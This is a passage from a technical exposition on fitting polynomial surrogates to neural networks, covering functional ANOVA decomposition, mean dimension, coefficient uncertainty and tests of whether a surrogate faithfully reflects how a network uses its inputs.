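Here $f_0$ is the average output. The main effect $f_i$ is the average output at a given value of $x_i$, minus $f_0$. The pairwise part $f_{ij}$ is the average output at given values of both inputs, minus $f_0$ and the two main effects. Parts with more inputs follow the same pattern. A rule like this is necessary because, as the textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* points out, an analyst could otherwise add any function of $x_i$ to $f_i$ and subtract it from $f_{ij}$ without changing the total.

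Each part averages to zero over any one of its inputs. When the inputs are independent, the parts are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $f$.

In a full quadratic with independent, centred inputs $c_i$, the pairwise part for inputs $i$ and $j$ is $b_{ij}c_ic_j$, with variance $b_{ij}^2s_i^2s_j^2$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of input $i$. The main effect of an input is the sum of its linear and squared terms. Its variance has to be computed from that sum, not term by term, because a skewed input is correlated with its own square.

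For example, NN2Poly's clearest demonstration uses the function $4X_1 - 3X_2X_3$. If the inputs are independent standard normals, the first term has variance 16 and the second has variance 9, so the main effect of $X_1$ accounts for 64% of the total variance and the interaction for 36%.

These shares depend on both the function and the input distribution. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ have a mean of 1 instead of 0, the second term becomes $-3c_2c_3 - 3c_2 - 3c_3 - 3$. The total variance rises from 25 to 43, the interaction's share falls to 21%, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ each gain a main effect with a 21% share. The function $x_1x_2$ is a single product, but if its inputs have means of 5 and standard deviations of 1, the interaction has only 1/51 of the variance, or 2%, and an additive model can explain the other 98%.

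### When the inputs are dependent

Correlated inputs make the parts correlated too, so their variances no longer add up to the total. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, then $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of 3. Each input contributes one unit, and the third comes from their covariance, which can't be attributed to either input alone. Splitting the covariance equally gives shares that add up to 100%, but a share can be negative. For $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the shares are 133% for $x_1$ and −33% for $x_2$.

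The best-known correction is Hooker's 2007 generalized functional ANOVA. It weights combinations of inputs by how common they are, because ordinary diagnostics can depend heavily on combinations that almost never occur. It also requires each part to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own inputs, so an interaction contains only what the main effects of its inputs can't explain.

This requirement can move most of an interaction into the main effects. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normals with correlation $\rho$. The additive function closest to $x_1x_2$ is

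$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \text{constant}$$

and it explains a share $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$ of the product's variance. The share is zero for independent inputs, 30% for a correlation of 0.3, and 95% for a correlation of 0.8. The function multiplies its inputs in all three cases. A corrected interaction share of 5% therefore means that an additive model would lose little on these data, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the network hardly multiplies the two inputs.

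For a quadratic surrogate, the analyst can approximate the correction by regressing each product column on the linear and squared columns of its two inputs. The residual is the interaction, and the fitted part goes to the main effects, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

Lengerich and colleagues apply a similar procedure, called purification, to models made of tables, such as boosted trees. They subtract the weighted average of each row of an interaction table and add it to the main effect, do the same for the columns, and repeat until all the averages are zero. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction of latitude and longitude before purification showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Many main effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign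 to those in other models, and purification brought the models' effects much closer together. The strength of the effects still depended on the weights used in the averages.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) turn Hooker's definition into an ordinary regression in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. Each column is a product of polynomials that average to zero, divided by the joint density of the column's inputs. Averaging over the data cancels the density, which leaves the column uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs. The proof requires inputs in a bounded range and a density that never gets close to zero there. In practice the analyst has to estimate the density, and Ferrere and colleagues don't analyse how errors in that estimate affect the parts.

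No correction can produce a unique answer if one input completely determines another, as in the building whose thermostat setting always mirrors the weather. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding’s decomposition* (2023) excludes this case in its proof of uniqueness. Categorical inputs have a similar problem when many combinations never occur, which *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) attributes to the data rather than to any particular method.

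### Finding out what a quadratic misses

A low R² against the network's outputs can have three causes: the effect of a single input may not be a parabola, two inputs may interact in a way that isn't a product, or three or more inputs may interact. To tell these apart, the analyst can fit two more surrogates to the same outputs. The first is an additive model with an arbitrary curve for each input, and the second adds an arbitrary surface for each pair of inputs. Boosted trees are convenient for both, since trees with one split give an additive model and trees with two splits give a pairwise one.

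Three functions show the possible patterns. The first is the Ishigami function, a standard test case that Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, also used to train networks:

$$(1 + 0.1\,x_3^4)\sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2$$

with independent inputs spread evenly from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The others are the building network on its nine combinations and the three-way AND. The table gives the best R² that each type of surrogate can reach.

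| Function | Linear and squared terms | Full quadratic | Flexible additive | Flexible pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Building | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Three-way AND | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

With independent inputs, the variance that the quadratic misses splits exactly:

- **Curvature in single inputs** is the gain from linear and squared terms to the flexible additive model. For Ishigami it is 0.54.
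- **Pairwise interactions that aren't products** are the gain from flexible additive to flexible pairwise, minus the gain that the products already gave the quadratic. This is 0.24 for Ishigami and 0.09 for the building.
- **Interactions of three or more inputs** are whatever the flexible pairwise model leaves unexplained, which is 0.14 for the AND.

The remedy depends on the cause. If curvature is missing, the analyst can add a cubic term, a spline or a transformed input. A plot of the residual $f - g$ against each input shows which one needs it. If a product term has the wrong shape for one pair's interaction, the analyst can replace it with a small table or surface. A pairwise model cannot capture interactions among three or more inputs, and fitting a narrower region is then usually more practical than adding thousands of triple products.

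A flexible pairwise model needs far more queries than a quadratic, and if it has too few, its errors look like missing higher-order interactions. One way to check for this is to double the number of queries and see whether the score rises. With many inputs, it also helps to discard most pairs first. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) approximates a trained model by a functional ANOVA model and screens the interactions before fitting it.

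In Ferrere and colleagues' tests on trained networks, low-order parts explained most of the output. For three of six datasets, they kept only main effects and got an R² to the network between 0.88 and 0.94. For the other three, they added pairwise interactions and got between 0.91 and 0.99. The 0.99 is the least convincing figure because it comes from a diabetes dataset with only 768 cases. That dataset has eight inputs, so a pairwise expansion of degree three per input already has 277 coefficients. All six scores come from flexible curves and surfaces, so a full quadratic could do considerably worse.

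### Mean dimension

Mean dimension, $D$, summarises how many inputs typically interact. It is the average number of inputs in a part of the functional ANOVA, weighting each part by its share of the variance. An additive function has $D = 1$, and $4X_1 - 3X_2X_3$ has $D = 0.64 \times 1 + 0.36 \times 2 = 1.36$.

$D$ limits how much variance the larger interactions can have. Let $q_k$ be the total share of the parts with exactly $k$ inputs. The shares add up to 1, so

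$$D - 1 = \sum_k k\,q_k - \sum_k q_k = q_2 + 2q_3 + 3q_4 + \cdots \;\ge\; 2\,(q_3 + q_4 + \cdots)$$

Interactions of three or more inputs therefore account for at most $(D-1)/2$ of the variance. If $D = 1.2$, this limit is 10%, so the best flexible pairwise model has an R² of at least 0.90. The true share can be much lower than the limit. The three-way AND has $D = 1.71$, which allows 36%, but its triple interaction accounts for only 14%. The bound also doesn't restrict the shape of the individual effects. The Ishigami function has $D = 1.24$ and no interactions of three inputs, but a full quadratic explains only 22% of its variance.

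An analyst can estimate $D$ without computing any of the parts. The analyst draws an input, redraws one of its coordinates, and records the change in the network's output. Half the mean squared change is the total variance of all the parts containing that coordinate. Adding these values over all coordinates counts each part's variance once for every coordinate it contains, so dividing the sum by the variance of $f$ gives $D$.

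Hoyt and Owen (2020) did this in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* for a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. The network has 784 input pixels and therefore more than $10^{236}$ possible parts, but the method needs only 784 sums. They drew the pixels independently from 13 distributions. $D$ was between 1.35 and 1.92 for the ten logits and between 2.83 and 36.12 for the probabilities, excluding two estimates for an output that hardly varied, which were above 784 and therefore impossible. Converting logits to probabilities creates interactions, as it did for the two switches.

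Hahn and colleagues measured other networks. These are the main results from both papers, with the limit that each value of $D$ implies:

| Network | Inputs | Output | $D$ | Most that interactions of three or more can have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Ishigami function | 3, independent | Prediction | 1.24 | 12% |
| Untrained ReLU network | 200, independent | Prediction | 1.86 | 43% |
| Digit classifier | 784 pixels, drawn independently | Logits | 1.35–1.92 | 18–46% |
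| Trained on a nuclear-waste simulator | 12, independent | Prediction | 2.10 | 55% |
| LeNet-5, photographs | Uncorrelated image components | Loss | 2.97 | 98.5% |
| DenseNet-121, photographs | Uncorrelated image components | Loss | 5.55 | No limit |
| ResNet-101, photographs | Uncorrelated image components | Loss | 7.91 | No limit |

(The indices published for the nuclear-waste network add up to 2.01 rather than 2.10, which hardly changes the limit.)

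The values for photographs aren't comparable with those for digits. For photographs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it mixes all the logits, and the inputs are combinations of pixels instead of single pixels. The definition of $D$ also requires independent inputs, and removing correlations doesn't make them fully independent. Comparing the three photograph networks with each other is fairer, and the deeper ones had higher values.

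The untrained network has a $D$ of 1.86, so a low $D$ may come mostly from the architecture, and theory supports this. Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, studied functions of a single weighted sum of independent normal inputs, which is what each unit in the first hidden layer computes. If the function has no jumps and its slope is limited, its mean dimension stays below a fixed bound however many inputs there are. For a ReLU unit whose potential is a standard normal, $D$ can't exceed 1.47. If the function has a jump, its mean dimension can grow with the square root of the number of inputs. A predicted class label jumps at the decision boundary, which is another reason to study the logit.

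The digit results also depend on unrealistic images. Even when Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel from its own distribution among real 7s, the images were noisy blurs. They found it reassuring that 13 such distributions gave similar values, but images from all 13 lack the connected strokes that the network learned to recognise.

### Uncertainty in the coefficients

A coefficient can vary depending on which queries the analyst happened to draw and which weights the network learned. These two sources of variation need separate estimates.

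To measure the first, the analyst keeps the network fixed, draws several fresh batches of queries, refits the polynomial to each, and takes the standard deviation of each coefficient. If drawing more queries is impractical, the analyst can reasonably resample the existing ones with replacement (the bootstrap) instead. The standard errors that regression software prints by default are less reliable, because they assume that the size of the errors is unrelated to the inputs, while a surrogate's errors are usually larger in some regions than in others. For a straight line fitted to $x^3$ on random, evenly spread queries, the default formula makes the standard error of the slope about a fifth too small.

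This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so an analyst with enough compute can make it negligible. The coefficients then describe this network precisely, but another network trained for the same task may have different ones.

To measure the second kind, the analyst retrains the network several times, with new random starting weights and resampled training data, and fits a surrogate to each version on the same queries. Changing only the starting weights would leave out the variation that comes from the data. Suppose a product's coefficient is −1.00 in the original network, with a standard error of 0.02 from the queries, and the coefficients of 20 retrained networks have a standard deviation of 0.30. The original network's coefficient is almost certainly between −0.95 and −1.05, but a newly trained network could easily have a coefficient of −0.5 or −1.5.

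Auditing a network in use requires only the first figure, but drawing conclusions about the task also requires the second, which published surrogates seldom include. The closest evidence comes from models that are additive by design. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) trained three kinds of additive model on five random samples of the California Housing and wine data and plotted their main effects. The curves varied much less for the paper's own model than for the two earlier kinds. The comparison is visual and covers only five samples, but it suggests that retraining can noticeably change main effects even when the model's form makes them easy to read.

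Large polynomials also produce false discoveries. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairwise products. If the network used none of them, about 225 of their estimated coefficients would still be more than two standard errors from zero by chance. The analyst can guard against this by choosing the terms that look important on one batch of queries and estimating their coefficients on another. Variance shares need a further correction because the square of a noisy coefficient is too large on average. This bias is tiny for one product but can add up to a substantial false share over thousands. Subtracting the squared standard error from each squared coefficient removes it.

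## When accuracy matches but the use of inputs differs

A coefficient can stay the same on every fresh batch of queries and still belong to an input that the network ignores, even when the surrogate's outputs closely match the network's. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate matched its network but predicted the true costs poorly. The surrogates in this section also match their networks, but some depend on different inputs than the network does, and others don't show how the network computes its output.

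### A product in place of a square

Suppose a network computes $f = x_1^2$ and ignores $x_2$. The inputs are standard Gaussians with a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$, like readings from two thermometers on the same wall. An analyst fits a surrogate that contains only an intercept and the product $x_1x_2$. Least squares gives

$$g = 0.05 + 1.00\,x_1x_2, \qquad R^2 = \frac{2\rho^2}{1+\rho^2} = 0.949$$

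With a correlation of 0.5, the same mistake gave an R² of only 0.4, which would make most analysts suspicious. Here the R² is high, and the equation appears to show a strong interaction between the thermometers.

Now the analyst shuffles the $x_2$ column, which makes the inputs independent, and runs both models on the new rows. The network's outputs stay the same, but the surrogate's outputs are now uncorrelated with them. The mean squared error is therefore the variance of $f$, which is 2, plus the surrogate's mean squared distance from the average of $f$, which is 1.8975. The R² falls to $1 - 3.8975/2 \approx -0.949$.

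The error is hard to detect on the original rows because the two inputs seldom differ much. When $x_1$ is 2, $x_2$ is usually within about 0.3 of 1.9, so $x_1x_2$ is close to $x_1^2$. Even a surrogate with only $x_2^2$, which omits the only input the network uses, would have an R² of 0.81.

A full quadratic would have avoided the mistake, as it did at a correlation of 0.5. If the network is not exactly quadratic, though, the correlation makes the coefficients much less precise. Suppose $f$ also contains a part that no quadratic can express, which accounts for 5% of the variance and behaves like random noise. With 1,000 queries, the product's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.01 for independent inputs. The analyst would need about 200,000 queries to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

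#### How the wrong term gets in

One cause of the difference is that the candidate terms include products of inputs but no squares. Regressions on ordinary data have the same problem. *To interact or not to interact* warns that nonlinearity can lead to spurious interactions, and *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes a real study in which omitting a squared term would have produced a two-way interaction.

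Sparse selection can also choose the wrong term when the squares are available. It gets $f = x_1^2$ right, because no other column matches the output perfectly. But consider an additive network that computes $x_1^2 + 0.5x_2^2$ on the same inputs. These are the best R² values for a surrogate with a single term:

| Term | R² to the network |
|---|---|
| $x_1^2$ | 0.978 |
| $x_2^2$ | 0.914 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.992 |

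A method that keeps only one term will keep the product, even though the network has no interaction between inputs. The product is also the first term to enter the equation as the analyst relaxes a lasso penalty. Ridge regression would instead spread the effect over all three terms.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found a related effect in transcoders, which are sparse models trained to predict a network layer's output from its input. His example layer computes the absolute value of each input separately. One repeated case, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to those three inputs together, although the layer has no such feature. The feature appeared only when training included both the repeated case and a penalty that favoured few active features. Olah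 describes the note as very preliminary.

Adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the layer's removed the feature in this example. Analysts can also check a polynomial by comparing its derivatives with the network's. For $f = x_1^2$, the network's gradient is $(2x_1, 0)$, while the surrogate's is approximately $(x_2, x_1)$. The mean squared difference between them is 55% of the network's mean squared gradient, so the surrogate accounts for 45% of the mean squared gradient but 95% of the output's variance. Analysts can calculate this on real records without shuffling anything.

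### The right function, computed another way

A surrogate can also have the right function without showing how the network computes it, as with the two building networks that gave identical outputs. A product offers another example, because it is a difference of two squares:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

A network with two units that each square a weighted sum can output the product exactly, although neither unit multiplies one input by the other. Another network could use three units:

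$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12x_1^2 - \tfrac12x_2^2$$

The surrogate is $x_1x_2$ for both networks, with an R² of 1 on any distribution.

ReLU networks can do something similar when each input is either −1 or 1. In that case $x_1x_2$ equals both $|x_1+x_2| - 1$ and $1 - |x_1-x_2|$. A network can compute either absolute value with two ReLU units, so one network can use only the sum of the inputs and another only their difference.

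Here the coefficient correctly describes the output, but it does not show that the network contains a unit that multiplies. An analyst can discover that $x_1x_2$ is the wrong surrogate for $x_1^2$ by querying the network on unusual inputs, but cannot distinguish the two squaring networks this way because they agree on every input. To tell them apart, the analyst has to look at the weights or intervene on the units.

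More elaborate replacement models can have the same problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders that span several layers on a toy model that computes true/false functions in a known way. The transcoders matched the model's behaviour but could rewrite a many-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

### Predictions, attributions and mechanisms

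In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured three levels of agreement between pairs of separately trained language models to find out when an open model can explain a closed one. None of their surrogates was a polynomial or was fitted to the model it stood in for.

Prediction fidelity compares each model's log-odds, the difference between its logits for two answers. Attribution fidelity compares how much the log-odds change when the experimenter removes a sentence or word from the prompt. Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the models, such as how far removing that text moves the final internal representation. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) uses the term internal fidelity for agreement between a surrogate's feature attributions and the original model's, which corresponds to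 attribution fidelity.

The main test used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The scores are squared correlations, and the internal comparisons cover only the open models.

| What the comparison covers | Median $r^2$ between models |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of removing a word | 0.168 |
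| Size of the internal change | 0.843 |
| Alignment of the internal change with the answer | 0.201 |
| Average attention to each part of the prompt | 0.904 |

Models that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the prompt. The score of 0.451 for sentences falls between the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got after shuffling the attributions and the 0.913 or higher that they got by repeating the same test. Attention was the most similar measure across models, but one model's average attention typically explained only 0.2% of the variance in another model's attributions.

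The gap between predictions and attributions arises partly because accurate models' outputs form two clusters, one for yes and one for no, which raises the overall correlation between their predictions. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For questions whose correct answer was no, they were 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much better than predictions, with medians of 0.559 against 0.214 for yes and 0.508 against 0.197 for no. Attribution fidelity is therefore not always lower than prediction fidelity, so an analyst has to measure both.

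An average can also hide useful agreement on some prompts. When one sentence in the passage strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's own answer, Qwen correctly identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for picking the sentence with the most words in common. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

The analyst can measure the first two levels by comparing the polynomial's outputs with the network's and then comparing how those outputs change. The analyst can compare the two at the third level only if the polynomial's terms refer to parts of the network, as they do when an experimenter switches off rows of weights.

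### Changing one input, then two

The most direct test is to change one input and see whether the network's output changes as the surrogate predicts. If input $i$ increases by $h$, a full quadratic predicts a change of

$$h\Big(b_i + 2b_{ii}x_i + \sum_{j\ne i} b_{ij}x_j\Big) + b_{ii}h^2$$

In the thermometer example, take $x_1 = 2$ and move $x_2$ from 1.6 to 2.2, well within its usual range for that $x_1$. The surrogate's output rises by 1.2, but the network's doesn't change, so the mistake shows up even on realistic inputs. R² barely reflects it because $x_2$ seldom varies much once $x_1$ is fixed, which keeps the errors small compared with the variance of $f$.

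One clear mismatch shows that the surrogate is wrong about an input at that point, but a match is only weak evidence about other points. The network may still use an input even if changing it has no effect, because another input may be able to take its place. For example, if a network outputs the larger of two inputs, lowering the smaller one doesn't change the output.

To test an interaction, the analyst changes two inputs separately and together:

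$$D = f(x_i+h,\,x_j+k) - f(x_i+h,\,x_j) - f(x_i,\,x_j+k) + f(x_i,\,x_j)$$

This is called the second difference. In a full quadratic, $D/(hk)$ equals $b_{ij}$ whatever the starting point or step sizes. For the network $x_1^2$, $D/(hk)$ is always zero, while the surrogate's coefficient is 1.

In real networks, the second difference usually varies with the starting point. For the building network, $f = |x_1 - x_2|$, steps of one unit from the four possible starting points give −2, −2, 0 and 0. Their average, −1, is the coefficient in the fitted quadratic, but none of the four values equals it. The pairwise effects in the three-way AND vary in the same way. Reporting the spread of $D/(hk)$ across many starting points shows how well a single number describes the interaction.

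As with local surrogates, the steps must be large enough to cross a ReLU network's corners. The number of queries is less of a problem. With 100 inputs, testing all 4,950 pairs from one starting point takes 5,051 queries, because pairs can share the queries that change only one input.

Agreement on second differences supports the claim that the network's output contains the interaction. It doesn't show how the network computes the interaction, since both squaring networks give exactly the same differences.

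### Shuffling correlated inputs

Shuffling tests many large changes at once. The analyst shuffles one column, runs the network and the surrogate on the new rows, and compares their outputs. The comparison must use the network's new outputs because the old ones belong to different inputs.

Shuffling either thermometer breaks the correlation and brings the R² down to −0.949, so the score doesn't show which input the surrogate has wrong. For that, the analyst can measure how much each model's output changes:

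| Change to the inputs | Mean squared change, network | Mean squared change, surrogate | R² on the new rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle $x_1$ | 4.00 | 3.80 | −0.95 |
| Shuffle $x_2$ | 0 | 3.80 | −0.95 |
| Redraw $x_1$ to suit $x_2$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Redraw $x_2$ to suit $x_1$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the analyst draws a new value for one input that is realistic given the other. This leaves the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged, so R² doesn't change either. But changing $x_2$ still changes the surrogate's output and not the network's.

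#### Are the shuffled inputs a fair test?

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against shuffling correlated inputs because it forces a model to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data. For example, if the inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows that describe pregnant men.

They illustrate the problem with data in which the output is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained 100 neural networks, whose outputs varied much more in regions far from the training data. Such fluctuations can make an irrelevant input look important. In another simulation with ten inputs, shuffling ranked two correlated inputs above three independent ones with equal coefficients, for both neural networks and random forests. Linear models fitted to the same data ranked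 the inputs correctly.

The usual reply is that fairness depends on the question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues for breaking the correlations between inputs when explaining a model and keeping them when learning about the data. It gives examples from credit risk and biology in which different choices work better. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice. But according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend breaking correlations in almost all cases, while Aas and colleagues object that in risk management this evaluates the model on input combinations that never occur in the data.

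The reply is convincing for a surrogate of a network. If the network's output changes when $x_2$ moves away from $x_1$, the network depends on $x_2$ there, even if $x_2$ has no influence in the world, and this dependence matters when one thermometer breaks. But a low R² on shuffled rows can mean either that the surrogate uses the wrong input on ordinary cases, or that it describes ordinary cases correctly while the network behaves erratically elsewhere.

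Redrawing an input realistically helps separate these, because it tests the surrogate only on ordinary cases, but it also weakens the signal. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that this kind of shuffling can substantially underestimate importance when inputs are highly correlated. In the table, the network's measured dependence on $x_1$ falls from 4.00 to 0.74, although $x_1$ is the only input it uses. The analyst also needs to know how $x_2$ is distributed for each value of $x_1$. A simple approximation is to shuffle $x_2$ only among rows with similar $x_1$.

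Hooker and Mentch also recommend dropping or shuffling an input and then training a new model. This avoids extrapolation, but it measures whether the task needs the input. A new network trained without $x_1$ could predict quite well from $x_2$, which would not show whether the existing network uses $x_1$. They also suggest fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs. This procedure produced the false interaction in the thermometer example, so it is safe only if the simple model can express what the network does.

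### Removing directions from images

With hundreds of pixels, testing inputs one at a time isn't very informative, because a network may hardly respond to any single pixel. Belrose and Rigg therefore removed whole directions from the input space of their handwritten-digit network. They took the linear surrogate calculated from the network's weights, which has one coefficient per pixel for each of the ten digits. A singular value decomposition turned these coefficients into ten perpendicular patterns of pixels, in order of strength. For each pattern $u_i$ they subtracted its contribution from every test image:

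$$x' = x - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

Removing four patterns brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 possible dimensions, brought it close to chance (about 10%), though people could still read the digits. The network's accuracy fell almost exactly in step with that of its linear and quadratic surrogates.

The linear surrogate was bound to fail once all ten patterns were gone, because its output no longer depends on the image. The network could still have worked by relying on nonlinear features that the linear surrogate misses, or on other pixels. The experiment supports Belrose and Rigg's conclusion that the surrogate captures features that are causally important to the network, but it doesn't show that the surrogate correctly describes how the network uses them.

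The thermometer example shows why. The product $x_1x_2$ has two directions, the sum of the inputs and their difference. Removing the sum turns each row into $\big(\tfrac12(x_1-x_2),\, -\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)\big)$. Because the two inputs were nearly equal, both entries are now close to zero. The variance of the network's output drops from 2 to about 0.001, and so does the surrogate's, even though the surrogate is wrong about $x_2$. The output variance of a network that computed $x_2^2$ would have dropped in the same way.

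A more revealing test is to remove a direction that should affect the surrogate and the network differently. Setting $x_2$ to zero makes the surrogate constant but leaves $x_1^2$ unchanged. For digits, the analyst could find patterns that strongly affect the surrogate but have little effect on another surrogate of similar fidelity, then check which surrogate better predicts the network's response when they are removed.

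#### Random directions and a second network

Belrose and Rigg report no results for other directions or for a separately trained network. Those results would help show what the fall in accuracy means.

Removing random directions from the images would test whether any comparable damage has the same effect. Ten directions chosen completely at random are too weak a control, because they remove on average only 1.3% of an image's squared length. A fairer control would use random directions that remove as much of the images' variation as the surrogate's patterns do. Another control would remove ten directions taken from a linear classifier fitted to the true labels, without using the network. If removing those does as much damage, the surrogate may have found what any digit classifier needs.

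Trying the patterns on a separately trained network would test this more directly. Suppose the patterns from network A reduce A's accuracy to 12% and network B's to 15%. Both networks depend on those patterns, so the experiment has mostly identified information that the task requires. If B's accuracy instead stayed at 80%, the patterns would reflect something specific to A. Testing B's patterns on both networks as well would help check whether one network is simply more fragile.

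Pearce and colleagues used a control of this kind, comparing the patterns from their bilinear network with random rearrangements. Careful comparison is less common elsewhere. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract details from 3,575 genomics papers on interpretable machine learning and found that 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the explanations, and most reported just one to three successful cases. One of the search terms was "attention mechanism", which can also refer to a type of network, so some of the papers may not have been mainly about explanation.

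Zhou and colleagues then ran five explanation methods, including LIME, on three DNA networks. For every pair of methods, the average rank correlation between their scores was at most 0.373. For two of the five proteins studied, SP1 and TBP, masking the highest-ranked letters barely affected one network's predictions, whichever method had ranked the letters.

Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since a gradient and the effect of deleting a letter measure different things. The masking test is stronger evidence, although masked DNA, like shuffled rows, can be criticized as unrealistic input. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing every explanation with random scores and every targeted masking with random masking. They also recommend evaluating a model's accuracy separately from the quality of its explanations.

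### Planting a known function

These tests all compare the surrogate with a network whose behaviour the analyst is still trying to work out. The analyst can instead try the whole procedure on a case where the correct answer is known, by training or building a suitable network or by adding a known function to an existing network's output.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, did the latter with models that predict the outcome of a stroke. They trained eight models, including two neural networks, and made three flawed copies of each. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a risk factor, and the third added a sudden step. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only query them and didn't know which had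 flaws.

Part of its task was to write a surrogate with linear terms, pairwise products and hinges (terms that are zero up to some value and then rise or fall in a straight line). The surrogates had a median of 128 terms and an average R² of 0.976 to the audited models. R² was lowest for the neural networks, at 0.941. The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

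A test with planted flaws also needs unflawed models, to measure how often the language model reports a problem when none was planted. It reported at least one in 21 of the 24 runs on unflawed models. Across all the runs, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model, and a high R² didn't prevent these false alarms.

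The high success rate may not carry over to other flaws, because the planted ones were large and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A description can also be faithful to the model without being true of patients. Of 601 unexpected relationships that the language model found in the clean models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs.

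An analyst can check for the thermometer error in the same way. For example, if $x_1$ is closely correlated with $x_2$, they can add $0.5x_1^2$ to the network's output and refit the surrogate on the same queries. The coefficient of $x_1^2$ should rise by 0.5 and the others should stay the same. Ordinary least squares with a full quadratic always passes, because the coefficients fitted to a sum of two functions are the sums of the coefficients fitted to each. A surrogate with only product terms fails, because the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ rises by 0.5 instead. The test is most useful for the lasso, where the result depends on the network and the penalty.

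Adding a function to the output doesn't test claims about mechanism, because the addition happens outside the network. To test those claims, the analyst needs networks with known weights, such as the two that compute $x_1x_2$ from squares, and a method that is supposed to distinguish them.
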